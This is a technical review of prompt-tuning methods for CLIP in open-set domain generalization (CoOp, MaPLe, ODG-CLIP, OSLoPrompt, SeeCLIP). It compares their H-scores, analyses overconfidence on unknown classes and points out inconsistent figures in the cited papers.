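| Multi-Dataset | 77.88 / 72.19 | 66.03 / 44.34 | 64.84 / 47.57 | 69.34 / 62.20 | 65.51 / 59.45 |
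| Mini-DomainNet | 84.50 / 68.94 | 61.13 / 68.34 | 60.63 / 56.30 | 74.67 / 60.57 | 73.60 / 62.56 |
| Printed average | 84.65 / 69.40 | 71.72 / 41.65 | 71.48 / 40.28 | 79.62 / 48.58 | 79.89 / 48.13 |

All four tuned methods have average H-scores at least 20 points below frozen CLIP's. The clearest comparison is on VLCS, where CoOp and frozen CLIP correctly label almost the same share of known images but their H-scores differ by 34 points.

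The H-score and the accuracy on known images together determine the share of unknown images that the system rejects:

$$A_{\text{unknown}}=\frac{H\,A_{\text{known}}}{2A_{\text{known}}-H}$$

For CoOp on PACS, this gives 0.2687 × 0.7877 / (1.5754 − 0.2687), or about 16%. For frozen CLIP, it gives about 64%. These are approximations, because the inputs are averages over four domains, but repeating the calculation for each domain and then averaging gives nearly the same results (16% and 65%). The same calculation for every cell gives these estimates of the share of unknown images rejected:

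| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Multi-Dataset | Mini-DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 64% | 60% | 52% | 67% | 58% |
| CoOp | 16% | 25% | 24% | 33% | 77% |
| CoCoOp | 20% | 23% | 22% | 38% | 53% |
| MaPLe | 33% | 29% | 21% | 56% | 51% |
| PromptSRC | 28% | 28% | 24% | 54% | 54% |

If these estimates are right, CoOp assigned about five out of six pictures of people in PACS to a class such as "horse" or "guitar".

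Singha and colleagues found a similar gap on the full DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six domains. On images in an unseen style, MaPLe and PromptSRC were five to six points more accurate than frozen CLIP on the known classes, but their H-scores were 13 and 11 points lower.

### How tuning raises confidence on unknown images

CoOp trains only on images of known classes. For one image with the correct class $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$, and its slopes with respect to the cosines are

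$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_y}=-\frac{1-p_y}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k}=\frac{p_k}{\tau}\quad(k\neq y).$$

Each training step therefore tends to raise the cosine with the correct name and lower the cosines with the others. This continues after the image has the right label because the loss can still fall, from 0.105 when the correct class has a probability of 90% to 0.010 at 99%. Both encoders are frozen, so training can only do this by changing the context vectors, which moves the text vectors and widens the gaps between an image's cosines.

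The moved text vectors also apply to images of unknown classes, which play no part in the loss.

Take the list "dog, cat, horse" again. Suppose the photograph of a dog has cosines of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 with the three names, and a picture of a person has 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22. If tuning doubled all the gaps, the top probabilities would change as follows:

| Image | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
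| dog | 95.0% ("dog") | 99.8% ("dog") |
| person | 66.5% ("horse") | 86.7% ("horse") |

Before tuning, a threshold of 75% accepts the dog and rejects the person. After tuning, it accepts both. The dog still scores higher than the person, so a new threshold of 95% would separate them again. Doubling every gap is the same as halving the temperature from 0.01 to 0.005. Real tuning changes some gaps more than others and may also change how the images rank, in which case no new threshold would fully restore the original separation.

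This is a problem of calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Liang and colleagues found that frozen CLIP is fairly well calibrated when every image belongs to a listed class. But any label for an image of an unlisted class is wrong, so higher confidence on such images always makes calibration worse. A model's calibration could therefore improve on listed classes while getting worse on unlisted ones.

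*The Finer the Better* also blames overconfidence, especially for unknown classes that resemble known ones, such as Siamese cats when only Persian cats are on the list, but it reports only accuracy and H-scores, which do not show how much the confidence rose. In *OSLoPrompt*, N C, Gupta and colleagues (2025) write that tuned prompts often struggle with diverse domains and that good confidence thresholds are hard to set for them. *Meta-Learning to Teach Semantic Prompts for Open Domain Generalization in Vision-Language Models* likewise concludes that recent prompt learning with CLIP does not separate known from unknown classes well. *OSLoPrompt* shares three authors with Singha and colleagues' paper, so its assessment is not fully independent of the figures above.

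The shared context may also fit the look of the training domains. Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2026), in *Domain-Invariant Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, tested a remedy for this on Mini-DomainNet with CLIP-B/16 and no unknown classes. Their method, DiCoOp, combines the learned context with class names to predict the class, and with the names of the domains to predict the domain. The training objective is

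$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}},$$

so the context improves when it predicts the class well and the domain badly. Average accuracy in the unseen domain rose from 82.3% for CoOp to 83.5% when all the context vectors served both tasks, and to 84.5% when half of them served each. The gain was largest for sketches (up to 3.4 points) and smallest for clip art (up to 0.6). Ordinary CoOp therefore seems to learn something specific to its training domains, but in this test it cost only about two points of accuracy.

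Singha and colleagues' results also suggest that fitting the domains matters for rejecting unknown categories. StyLIP, which computes its prompt vectors from the visual style of each image, had an average H-score of 62.77%, the highest among the prompt-tuning methods that rejected images by confidence alone but below frozen CLIP's 69.40%.

### Why CoOp also mislabelled known images

CoOp's accuracy on PACS is 97.11% in the closed test, where every class is known, but 78.77% in the open one. Rejected known images might count as errors in the open test. The class splits also differ, which could make the training itself worse. The figures for each test domain help to decide between these explanations:

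| Test domain | Frozen CLIP, closed | Frozen CLIP, open | CoOp, closed | CoOp, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 96.21% | 96.87% | 97.85% | 96.23% |
| Cartoon | 98.07% | 98.65% | 98.64% | 46.77% |
| Photo | 98.65% | 99.75% | 99.70% | 89.04% |
| Sketch | 86.62% | 85.38% | 92.23% | 83.05% |

Rejection of known images seems unlikely to explain the fall, about 70% of which comes from cartoons. For rejection to explain it, CoOp must have rejected about half of the known cartoons, but its H-score of 21.20% and accuracy of 46.77% on cartoons imply that it rejected only about 14% of the unknown ones, which show people. Its confidence would therefore have to be much higher for cartoons of people than for cartoons of dogs and houses. On VLCS, accuracy rises by about nine points from the closed to the open test for both CoOp and frozen CLIP, presumably because "person" is no longer one of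 the classes to recognise. If rejected known images counted as errors, rejecting many of them would have lowered those figures.

The difference in training looks like the better explanation. In the closed test, every training domain contains all seven classes. In the open test, each contains three, and guitars, horses and houses each occur in only one domain. If the only houses in training are sketches, a context that makes "house" fit sketches in general will lower the loss, but it won't help with cartoons. Frozen CLIP isn't tuned, so it can't have this problem, and its average accuracy hardly changes (94.89% and 95.16%). CoCoOp, which like CoOp tunes only the text side, also lost a lot of accuracy on cartoons and reached 72.80%. MaPLe and PromptSRC, which tune both encoders, kept 95.46% and 96.24%.

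The estimates of 16% and 64% for rejected images assume that the H-score was calculated from the printed accuracy. That may be wrong, because ODG-CLIP's printed accuracy of 99.17% and H-score of 99.67% on sketches would require rejecting 100.2% of the unknown images. Averaging over several runs can't produce this. One of the figures may be a misprint, or Singha and colleagues may have measured accuracy before applying the threshold.

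In the latter case, CoOp's low H-score of 26.87% could mean that it accepts too many unknown images or that its threshold is too strict. An overly strict threshold would produce this score if the system rejected every unknown image but accepted and correctly labelled only 15.5% of the known ones. Accepting too many unknown images is the more likely explanation, because training with the cross-entropy loss normally raises confidence on known classes. Separate results for known and unknown images would show which explanation is correct, but neither paper reports them.

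### Unstated thresholds and copied figures

Singha and colleagues reject an image when its highest probability over the known classes is low. Neither their paper nor *The Finer the Better* gives the cut-off or explains how it was chosen. This matters because a cut-off that suits frozen CLIP will be too low for a model that has become more confident.

CoOp's H-scores are lower than they would be if it rejected images at random. On PACS, where its accuracy is 78.77%, rejecting a random half of all images would mean accepting and correctly labeling 39.4% of the known images and rejecting 50% of the unknown ones, for an H-score of 44%. CoOp's actual score is 26.87%. Random rejection would also have beaten it on VLCS (48% against 39%) and Office-Home (42% against 36%). Either CoOp's confidence separates known from unknown images worse than chance, or the threshold suited it badly. The second is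 more plausible, and an AUROC would show how much of the gap the threshold explains, but neither paper reports one.

The figures in the two papers also come from a single set of experiments. The figures for frozen CLIP and the four tuned methods in *The Finer the Better* match those of Singha and colleagues to the second decimal. The newer table leaves out a sixth collection, the handwritten and printed digits of Digits-DG, but its reported averages still include it. Without Digits-DG, the average H-scores are 70.89% for frozen CLIP, 43.01% for CoOp, 41.64% for CoCoOp, 49.53% for MaPLe and 48.90% for PromptSRC.

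*The Finer the Better* also repeats an apparent error from Singha and colleagues, who give CoOp an average accuracy of 72.30% in the closed test on Mini-DomainNet, although their figures for the four domains average 75.30%. The later paper uses the 72.30% figure to calculate an overall average. It therefore adds no independent evidence about the older methods. It also describes its set-up differently. According to its text, the training domains share a common set of classes, and Multi-Dataset combines Office-Home, PACS and VLCS. Singha and colleagues give each training domain its own subset of classes and build Multi-Dataset from other collections.

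Some of the original figures look odd too. Two older methods that do not use CLIP, CuMix and MixStyle, have the same average accuracy (42.18%) and the same average H-score (46.91%) on Multi-Dataset, although their results differ in every domain. On Office-Home, the H-scores imply that CLIPN rejected 89% of unknown clip art but only about 17% of unknown images in each of the other three domains. Neither proves a mistake, but both are good reasons for someone else to repeat the experiments.

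Mini-DomainNet is the only collection where CoOp's H-score nearly matches frozen CLIP's (68.34% and 68.94%). CoOp seems to reject more unknown images there (77% against 58%) but label far fewer known ones correctly. The long class list might explain this, since probability spread over 90 names leads a fixed threshold to reject more images. But the full DomainNet has 300 known classes, and CoOp's H-score there is 27.18%, compared with 45.79% for frozen CLIP.

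The Mini-DomainNet results may also rest on few images. The accuracies of frozen CLIP, CoOp and CoCoOp in all four domains are multiples of half a point, as they would be if each test used 200 images of known classes, five for each of the 40. In that case, chance alone would typically move an accuracy near 60% by three or four points. The CoOp results are also uncertain because Khoee and colleagues measured an accuracy of 82.3% for CoOp in the closed test, against 72.30% or 75.30% in Singha and colleagues' paper. Part of that difference comes from the stronger CLIP-B/16, but the training set-ups also differ.

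On ImageNet-X, CoOp's AUROC was two points higher than MCM's, so prompt tuning does not always damage the ranking of known and unknown images. ImageNet-X has far more known classes than PACS, and each class had the same number of training images, all ordinary photographs. The choice of measure may matter more than these differences, since a general rise in confidence can leave AUROC almost unchanged while the H-score falls sharply. On iWildCam, however, CoOp's AUROC was five points lower than MCM's, so tuning can damage the ranking too.

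### Tuning with an incomplete class list

*Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that tune CLIP on unlabelled images. These methods use frozen CLIP to label the images, then tune the prompt on the most confident labels. Normally the class list covers everything in the images. Qin and colleagues left out 20%, 30% or 40% of the names during tuning but kept the images of those classes in the training set. At test time they restored the full list and included no "unknown" answer, so a threshold can't explain their results. An ecologist might do something similar by tuning a model for a few target species and later adding the names of others that appear in the same camera-trap pictures.

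During tuning, an image whose class name is missing from the list can only be given a name that is on it. If "wolf" is missing and "husky" is present, the model trains on many wolf images as huskies. This is worse than in the PACS test, where the training data contained no images of the unknown class. After tuning, the model still favours the names used in tuning, even when the correct name is back on the list.

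Qin and colleagues tested ten existing methods, including frozen CLIP, and a new one of their own with CLIP-B/32 on eight collections: textures, aircraft, birds, flowers, pets, cars, satellite images and the small photographs of CIFAR-100. These are average accuracies over all classes, for a selection of the methods:

| Method | 20% of names omitted | 30% omitted | 40% omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
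| Frozen CLIP | 54.79% | 54.79% | 54.79% |
| FPL | 55.83% | 54.84% | 54.57% |
| GRIP | 52.49% | 49.85% | 48.61% |
| MCM as a filter | 51.35% | 50.36% | 50.18% |
| BGAT | 52.84% | 51.92% | 51.87% |
| M-Tuning | 56.05% | 55.15% | 54.26% |
| LSR (their method) | 58.52% | 57.72% | 57.13% |

(Frozen CLIP's accuracy doesn't change because it has no tuning and always gets the full list at test time.)

FPL tunes on the images with the most confident predictions for each listed class. GRIP repeats this in rounds, adding more images each time, which may give wrong labels more chances to spread. With 40% of the class names missing, all nine existing tuning methods did worse than frozen CLIP on average.

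Two methods that filter out doubtful training images had lower average accuracy than plain FPL at every level of omission. One chose the images using MCM over the incomplete list, and the other, BGAT, set a threshold automatically by fitting two overlapping groups to the scores. An image of an omitted class that closely resembles a listed one can score high enough to pass the filter under the wrong class name. M-Tuning, which adds extra words to the list during tuning, did better than the filters.

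Qin and colleagues' method, LSR (Label Space Reconstruction), creates stand-ins for the missing names. It first trains a small linear network that turns an image vector into seven artificial word vectors, which CLIP's text encoder processes as if they were a class name. The network learns from confidently labelled images of listed classes to produce words whose text vector matches that of the right class. LSR then applies the network to all the unlabelled images and sorts the resulting text vectors into twice as many clusters as there are listed classes. It discards clusters that fit very few images. From each remaining cluster, it takes the artificial words nearest the centre and uses them as a class name. Finally, it tunes the prompt on both the real and the artificial names, so that an image of a wolf can get a label other than "husky".

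The clusters matched 65% to 92% of the omitted classes on four of the collections. To measure the pull towards the listed names, Qin and colleagues calculated the share of images from omitted classes that the tuned model assigned to any omitted class, correct or not. On average, this share was 4.2 to 5.1 points higher with LSR than with the best other tuning method. Accuracy on the omitted classes was 4.4 to 5.7 points higher. Frozen CLIP scored about the same as LSR on both measures, so LSR's main achievement was avoiding the damage that tuning usually does to performance on omitted classes.

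The gains from tuning varied widely between collections. With 40% of the class names omitted, LSR was 2.3 points more accurate than frozen CLIP on average, but the gain was 10 points on satellite images and averaged only 1.2 points over the other seven collections. Without the artificial names, tuning on the listed classes alone raised average accuracy over six of the collections only slightly, from 55.16% to 55.49%. Accuracy rose by eight points on satellite images but fell below that of frozen CLIP on flowers, aircraft, birds, pets and cars.

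Some methods did less harm with a newer encoder, PE-Core-B/16. The simple FPL method averaged 72.0% over five collections, slightly above the untuned model's 71.1%, while GRIP fell to 68.2% and LSR reached 74.0%.

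## Training a prompt for the unknown class on generated images

Prompt tuning on images of known classes alone gives the model no training examples of unknown classes, and someone still has to choose a cut-off for rejecting images as unknown. Three related methods, ODG-CLIP (2024), OSLoPrompt (2025) and SeeCLIP (November 2025), try to solve both problems by adding an "unknown" class with its own prompt and training that prompt on generated images that stand in for unknown classes.

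### An extra class instead of a threshold

With $C$ known classes, the unknown class is number $C+1$. The softmax then runs over all $C+1$ prompts, and the system answers "unknown" when

$$s_{C+1} > \max_{k\le C} s_k,$$

that is, when the image fits the unknown prompt better than any class name. Here are three images with invented cosines:

| Image | dog | cat | horse | unknown | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
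| clear photograph of a dog | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 | dog |
| photograph of a person | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 | unknown |
| blurred photograph of a dog | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 | unknown |

Each image's cosine similarity with the unknown prompt serves as its threshold, so no one has to choose a fixed one. As the third row shows, the method can still reject a hard known image. The boundary depends on the training images, so poorly chosen images can do the same damage as a poorly chosen threshold. The method resembles NegLabel but uses one learned vector instead of 10,000 fixed words.

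The word "unknown" is not enough by itself to detect unknown categories, because frozen CLIP matches "a photo of an unknown" to pictures whose captions contained that word. Negation doesn't work well either, because few captions on the web describe what a picture lacks, and CLIP often matches "no dog" to pictures with dogs. CLIPN adds a text encoder trained on "no" prompts, which aims to teach CLIP the "semantics of negations", as The Decoder's *CLIPN* puts it. CLIPN ranked images better than MCM on ImageNet-X, but its average H-score in Singha and colleagues' tests on several image domains was only 52.27%, against 69.40% for frozen CLIP. Adding prompt vectors computed from each image's style, as in StyLIP, raised it to 69.43%, essentially no gain over frozen CLIP.

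Other methods learn text for unknown classes using only images of known classes, without generated images. NegPrompt, from *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out of Distribution Detection* (2024), learns several negative prompts for each class name, and these can transfer to class names not seen in training. *Unknown Text Learning for CLIP-Based Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* optimises "universal unknown words" with only a few images of each known class.

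### How ODG-CLIP makes and uses its images

ODG-CLIP, from Singha and colleagues, generates pseudo-unknown images with Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image model. The text prompts have the form "a sketch of an unknown class", with "sketch" replaced by the name of a training domain. The generated images share the style of the known images but should differ in content.

That request alone isn't specific enough. For PACS, the generator kept drawing people and guitars, and guitars are a known class. ODG-CLIP therefore also supplies a negative prompt that lists the known class names. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step it makes one estimate of the noise from the positive prompt, $\epsilon_{\text{pos}}$, and another from the negative prompt, $\epsilon_{\text{neg}}$, and combines them as

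$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{neg}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{pos}}-\epsilon_{\text{neg}}),$$

where $w$ is greater than 1. The picture moves towards the request and away from the listed names. Without the negative prompt, the H-score on Mini-DomainNet fell from 94.48% to 89.78%.

Some generated pictures still came out nearly blank, so ODG-CLIP discards any picture whose grey values have an entropy below 0.2. This entropy describes how varied the brightness is and is unrelated to the entropy of the model's predictions. The remaining pictures make up at most a quarter of the batch size for each training domain, since too many would bias the model towards "unknown".

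Each prompt in ODG-CLIP consists of a domain token, four learned vectors and the class name, in that order. A single trained layer produces the domain token, which is one word vector, from the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the image's CLIP vector. Because the token comes from the image, the method can compute one for a domain absent from training.

ODG-CLIP also alters the image. For every candidate class, it computes the difference between the text vectors of two prompts, one with the class name and one with only the domain token. A small network enlarges this difference to the size of the image and adds it as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. Another layer reduces the four channels to three, and CLIP's frozen image encoder processes the result. A consistency loss keeps the difference vectors of each class similar across domains. As described, the method needs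 a separate pass through the image encoder for every candidate class, so an image from Mini-DomainNet, with 90 known classes plus the unknown class, would need 91 passes instead of the one CLIP needs.

### What the generated images add

Singha and colleagues also gave six existing tuning methods an unknown prompt and the same generated images. These are the average H-scores of five of them over six collections:

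| Method | Rejection by confidence | Unknown prompt and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 41.65% | 72.99% |
| CoCoOp | 40.28% | 74.69% |
| MaPLe | 48.58% | 75.64% |
| PromptSRC | 48.13% | 78.35% |
| StyLIP | 62.77% | 78.64% |

The sixth method, LASP, adds a loss that compares prompts with other texts. It reached 74.34% with the generated images. MaPLe gained 27 points. Judging by its accuracy and H-score, MaPLe rejected about 75% of the pictures of people in PACS, up from 33%, and 77% of the unknown images in Office-Home, up from 21%.

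Frozen CLIP scores 69.40%, so most of the improvement undoes the damage from tuning, and MaPLe ends up about six points above the untuned model. On VLCS, all six methods score between 70.5% and 73.3%, so none clearly beats frozen CLIP's 72.94%. The new versions both train on extra images and drop the confidence cut-off. The cut-offs were never stated and seem to have suited the tuned models badly, so part of the 27-point gain may come from dropping them. Running MaPLe with a well-chosen cut-off would separate the two effects.

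ODG-CLIP's own average is 90.84%. Its ablations, which remove one component at a time, show where the rest comes from. The table averages four collections (PACS, Office-Home, Multi-Dataset and Mini-DomainNet):

| Version | H-score |
|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP with a confidence threshold | 70.4% |
| CoOp with unknown prompt and generated images | 76.2% |
| StyLIP with unknown prompt and generated images | 82.6% |
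| ODG-CLIP without altered images or consistency loss | 83.6% |
| ODG-CLIP with altered images, without consistency loss | 90.1% |
| Full ODG-CLIP | 95.1% |

The domain token does about as well as StyLIP's more elaborate style prompts. The last 11 points come from altering the image and keeping the alterations consistent, neither of which directly concerns unknown classes.

The realism of the generated pictures seems to matter less than one might expect. ODG-CLIP averaged 90.5% over the same four collections when trained on blends of two known images (a method called CuMix), and 87.9% when trained on images from OpenGAN, an older generator. The blends did better than the OpenGAN images even though their Inception Score, which measures how recognisable and varied generated pictures are, was lower (1.18 against 1.35). Stable Diffusion's score was 6.67.

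### Near unknowns from one example per class

ODG-CLIP needs many labelled images, and its generated images are often so unlike the known classes that rejecting them teaches the model little about unknown classes that resemble known ones. OSLoPrompt, from N C and colleagues, addresses both weaknesses by training on one or five images per known class and prompting an image generator for pseudo-unknown images that resemble the known classes.

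OSLoPrompt first uses GPT-4o, a language model, to list categories that are closely related to the known classes but visually distinct from them. For PACS, the list includes wolf, fox and hyena for "dog", rhinoceros for "elephant", mandolin and banjo for "guitar", and castle and hut for "house". Stable Diffusion then generates images of each category in the styles of the training domains, and OSLoPrompt applies the same blank-image filter as ODG-CLIP. The Fréchet distance between the generated and known images, where lower means more similar, is 8.14, compared with 13.04 for ODG-CLIP's images.

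With so few examples, freely learned prompt vectors easily overfit. OSLoPrompt ties them to hand-written prompts such as "sketch of a dog" through a loss that grows with the angle between their text vectors. It adds four attributes per class from GPT-4o to the hand-written prompts (fur, snout, tail and paw pads for a dog), weighted by how well each fits the image. Two of the four vectors in the learned prompt are learned freely, and the other two come from vectors trained inside the image encoder, so that the text and image prompts are learned together. OSLoPrompt has 1.21 million trainable parameters, compared with 16.3 million in ODG-CLIP.

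N C and colleagues report no result for frozen CLIP, but they use the same class splits as Singha and colleagues, whose figures can serve for a rough comparison. Each cell gives the accuracy on known classes, then the H-score, in percent:

| Collection | Frozen CLIP | ODG-CLIP, 1 image | OSLoPrompt, 1 image | OSLoPrompt, 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 95.16 / 76.77 | 68.89 / 75.56 | 92.71 / 94.86 | 93.72 / 95.01 |
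| VLCS | 91.84 / 72.94 | 52.43 / 54.70 | 78.89 / 76.89 | 79.04 / 77.34 |
| Office-Home | 81.43 / 63.62 | 48.69 / 52.93 | 69.73 / 64.04 | 75.33 / 62.08 |
| Multi-Dataset | 77.88 / 72.19 | 63.74 / 69.53 | 76.30 / 74.49 | 79.75 / 80.05 |
| Mini-DomainNet | 84.50 / 68.94 | 61.05 / 65.50 | 69.00 / 67.57 | 74.52 / 66.58 |
| Average | 86.16 / 70.89 | 58.96 / 63.64 | 77.32 / 75.57 | 80.47 / 76.21 |

OSLoPrompt's average H-score is 12 points higher than ODG-CLIP's with one image per class and 9 points higher with five, where ODG-CLIP scores 67.20%. With one image per class, it is only 4.7 points higher than frozen CLIP's, and most of that gain comes from PACS. The gain averages 1.3 points on the other four datasets, and accuracy on known classes is about 9 points lower than frozen CLIP's over all five. A user with one labelled image per class might do as well with frozen CLIP.

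Some of the results for competing methods are too weak to be informative. After training on one image per class, PromptSRC with an unknown prompt labelled only 35.7% of the known PACS images correctly, and its H-score implies that it rejected only about 22% of the images of people. Frozen CLIP labels 95% of those known images correctly with no training, so the PromptSRC run probably went wrong.

Swapping the training images shows how much the choice of stand-ins matters. These are H-scores for OSLoPrompt with one labelled image per class:

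| Pseudo-unknown images | Office-Home | Mini-DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| ODG-CLIP's generic pictures | 41.09% | 49.07% |
| Blends of two known images | 57.26% | 64.85% |
| Pictures of GPT-4o's near unknowns | 64.04% | 67.57% |

Generic pictures did worse than blends by about 16 points on both collections. Singha and colleagues had found the opposite, with generic pictures ahead by 4.5 points on average. The amount of training data may explain the reversal. With one training image per known class, the model has little information about where each class ends, and pictures that resemble no known class don't add to it. But ODG-CLIP, trained on the same generic pictures with one image per class, reached 52.93% and 65.50%, so the rest of the method matters too.

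More labelled images did not always help. When training increased from one to five images per class, OSLoPrompt's accuracy on Office-Home rose by almost six points, but its estimated rejection of unknown images fell from roughly 60% to 54%. N C and colleagues attribute the lower H-score to mild overfitting. The test samples may also be too small to show whether the change is real. In the "art" domain, the accuracies are consistent with a test of only 76 known images, with 45 classified correctly after training on one image per class and 51 after training on five. With so few images, chance alone typically moves a figure near 60% by five or six points.

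### Perturbed parts in SeeCLIP

SeeCLIP, the method in *The Finer the Better*, goes further toward near unknowns. It tries to describe each known class by its parts, then generates images in which those parts are slightly wrong.

CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches and produces a vector $f_i$ for each. SeeCLIP learns four query vectors per class, and each query $q^{(k)}$ gives every patch a weight and averages the patches accordingly:

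$$w_i^{(k)}=\frac{\exp(q^{(k)}\cdot f_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q^{(k)}\cdot f_j)},\qquad v^{(k)}=\sum_i w_i^{(k)} f_i.$$

The four results are the part tokens. The parts are unlabeled, but in the published examples the queries correspond to sensible ones, such as a dog's ears, nose and mouth, or an elephant's ear, tusk, trunk and hind leg. The prompt for a known class consists of a domain token, the four part tokens and the class name. The unknown prompt has a domain token, three learned vectors and a trainable label "unknown".

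To make a pseudo-unknown image, SeeCLIP adds a little random noise to the part tokens of a known image and gives them to Stable Diffusion, with positive and negative prompts like ODG-CLIP's. The generated image should look like the known class overall but differ in its details. In the paper's motivating example, a model with "cat" as a known class trains on pictures of desks as unknowns, and may learn to reject desks but still accept tigers as cats.

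Two paired losses then place the unknown prompt. The cohesion loss keeps it near the known classes by penalising its squared distance from the average of their text vectors. The repulsion loss should keep it apart from them. According to the text, it "pushes the unknown prompt away from all known embeddings", but the printed formula is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\max\big(0,\ \delta-\text{sim}(p_{\text{unk}},X_c)\big),\qquad \delta=0.2,$$

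where $\text{sim}(p_{\text{unk}},X_c)$ is the cosine between the unknown prompt and images of class $c$. If the cosine is 0.30, this loss is 0, and if it is 0.10, the loss is 0.10. Training would therefore raise low similarities to at least 0.2, the reverse of the stated aim, and both paired losses would draw the unknown prompt towards the known classes. Exchanging the two terms, to give $\max(0,\ \text{sim}-\delta)$, would produce the intended effect.

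A misprint is the likelier explanation, because removing this loss lowered the average H-score by 1.60 points, whereas removing a loss that worked against the method would probably have raised it. This evidence is indirect, and only the code that produced the results could settle the matter. Anyone who rebuilds SeeCLIP from the printed formula would be training something different from what the text describes. The printed classification loss also omits the unknown prompt from its denominator, which covers only the $C$ known prompts. If the code did the same, known images would never push the unknown prompt away through that loss, and only the repulsion loss could do so.

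*The Finer the Better* also gives an upper bound on the error in an unseen domain. The bound adds $\pi^{\text{unk}}\cdot R^{\text{OS}}$, the share of unknown images times the rate at which they receive a known label, to the usual terms for the error on the training domains and the distance between domains. The bound applies to any classifier. The paper argues that SeeCLIP makes the added term smaller because near unknowns force a model to learn the core features of each class. This is plausible, but the evidence has to come from the experiments.

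### SeeCLIP's results and ablations

The printed average H-score is 95.66%, and *The Finer the Better* compares it with 90.84% for ODG-CLIP, a lead of almost five points. But the ODG-CLIP figure, like the other copied averages, still includes Digits-DG, where ODG-CLIP scored only 78.27%. On the same five collections the lead is 2.3 points:

| Collection | Frozen CLIP | ODG-CLIP | SeeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
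| PACS | 76.77% | 99.70% | 99.97% |
| VLCS | 72.94% | 86.53% | 89.49% |
| Office-Home | 63.62% | 96.08% | 98.97% |
| Multi-Dataset | 72.19% | 90.00% | 92.80% |
| Mini-DomainNet | 68.94% | 94.48% | 97.06% |
| Average of the five | 70.89% | 93.36% | 95.66% |

The ablations add SeeCLIP's components to frozen CLIP one by one. Averaged over the four collections in that test (all but VLCS), the H-scores are:

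| Components | H-score |
|---|---|
| None (frozen CLIP) | 70.4% |
| Perturbed images | 80.0% |
| Paired losses | 83.7% |
| Part tokens | 86.7% |
| Perturbed images and paired losses | 89.5% |
| Part tokens and perturbed images | 91.8% |
| Part tokens and paired losses | 93.5% |
| All three | 97.2% |

The generated images are the weakest of the three components when used alone, and they add 3.7 points when combined with the other two. If these figures are right, a method can achieve most of this performance without any pseudo-unknown images, by describing the known classes better and placing the unknown prompt relative to them. SeeCLIP still averages 95.7% when ODG-CLIP's generic pictures replace its own perturbed ones, so making the pseudo-unknowns closer to the known classes added 1.5 points here, a small fraction of OSLoPrompt's gain from doing so with one labelled image per class.

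### Figures that do not fit together

SeeCLIP's H-score of 99.97% on PACS cannot follow from its accuracy of 99.90%. Even if the system rejected every unknown image, the H-score would be

$$\frac{2\times 0.9990\times 1}{0.9990+1}=99.95\%.$$

Averaging over four domains or several runs can't explain the discrepancy, because the average of the H-scores can never exceed the value calculated from the average accuracy. Measuring accuracy before rejection can't explain it either, since rejection can only reduce the share of known images that get the right label. The same reasoning applies to ODG-CLIP's impossible pair of scores on sketches. The difference is tiny, but it means that at least one of the two numbers is wrong or that they count images differently, for instance if one is averaged over classes and the other over images. Another table in *The Finer the Better* gives 99.7% for the same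 PACS experiment, whereas 99.97% would round to 100.0%, so a dropped digit may be the cause.

A more serious puzzle is SeeCLIP's high accuracy without the alignment loss, which ties each image to the prompt of its class. This is its only loss that depends on which known class an image belongs to. The others concern the position of the unknown prompt and the size of the part tokens. Without the alignment loss, the model has no way to learn the labels, so its accuracy should be near or below frozen CLIP's. Yet the paper reports 97.5% on Office-Home, compared with 81.43% for frozen CLIP, and 95.1% on Mini-DomainNet, compared with 84.50%. Perhaps the experiment kept another supervised loss that the formula leaves out, since the gains have no other evident source.

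The comparison of image generators is also hard to accept as it stands. *The Finer the Better* tested SeeCLIP with OpenGAN's images, as Singha and colleagues had tested ODG-CLIP:

| With OpenGAN's images | PACS | Office-Home | Multi-Dataset | Mini-DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODG-CLIP | 91.35% | 90.23% | 80.41% | 89.76% |
| SeeCLIP | 92.18% | 91.05% | 81.23% | 90.58% |
| Difference | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

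Two different methods would not normally differ by the same amount on four collections. With blended images, the difference is again 0.82 on both Multi-Dataset and Mini-DomainNet. SeeCLIP averages 91.4% with blended images and 88.8% with OpenGAN's images, both lower than the 93.5% for the version with no generated images. Bad stand-ins can do harm, as OSLoPrompt's experiments suggest, but the regular differences make these rows weak evidence for it.

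ODG-CLIP gives unexpected results even in tests without unknown classes. One of the four domains in VLCS comes from LabelMe, an older photo collection. In the closed test, ODG-CLIP labels 92.63% of its images correctly, while the ten other methods that Singha and colleagues list, including frozen CLIP, label between 63% and 77%. The altered images must account for this gain, because there is nothing to reject, and a lead of 16 points over the next best method deserves an independent check. When N C and colleagues trained seven methods on one ImageNet photograph per class and tested them on four ImageNet variants, ODG-CLIP came last, with an average accuracy of 46.05% against 49.02% for CoOp. Three of ODG-CLIP's developers also took part in that test, so careless handling of ODG-CLIP seems an unlikely reason, but training its 16 million parameters on so little data would put it at a disadvantage.

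### From seven classes to open use

The only unknown class in PACS is "person", which looks little like any of the six known classes. An H-score near 100% there shows that a model can separate people from four kinds of animal, guitars and houses. It may show even less for ODG-CLIP, because the image generator tended to draw people when nothing prevented it. If the negative prompt listed only the six training classes, people would have remained among the pseudo-unknown images, and the unknown prompt would have been trained on the class used to test it. If the negative prompt also listed "person", as the description of "person" as a known class suggests, then the set-up used knowledge of the test class.

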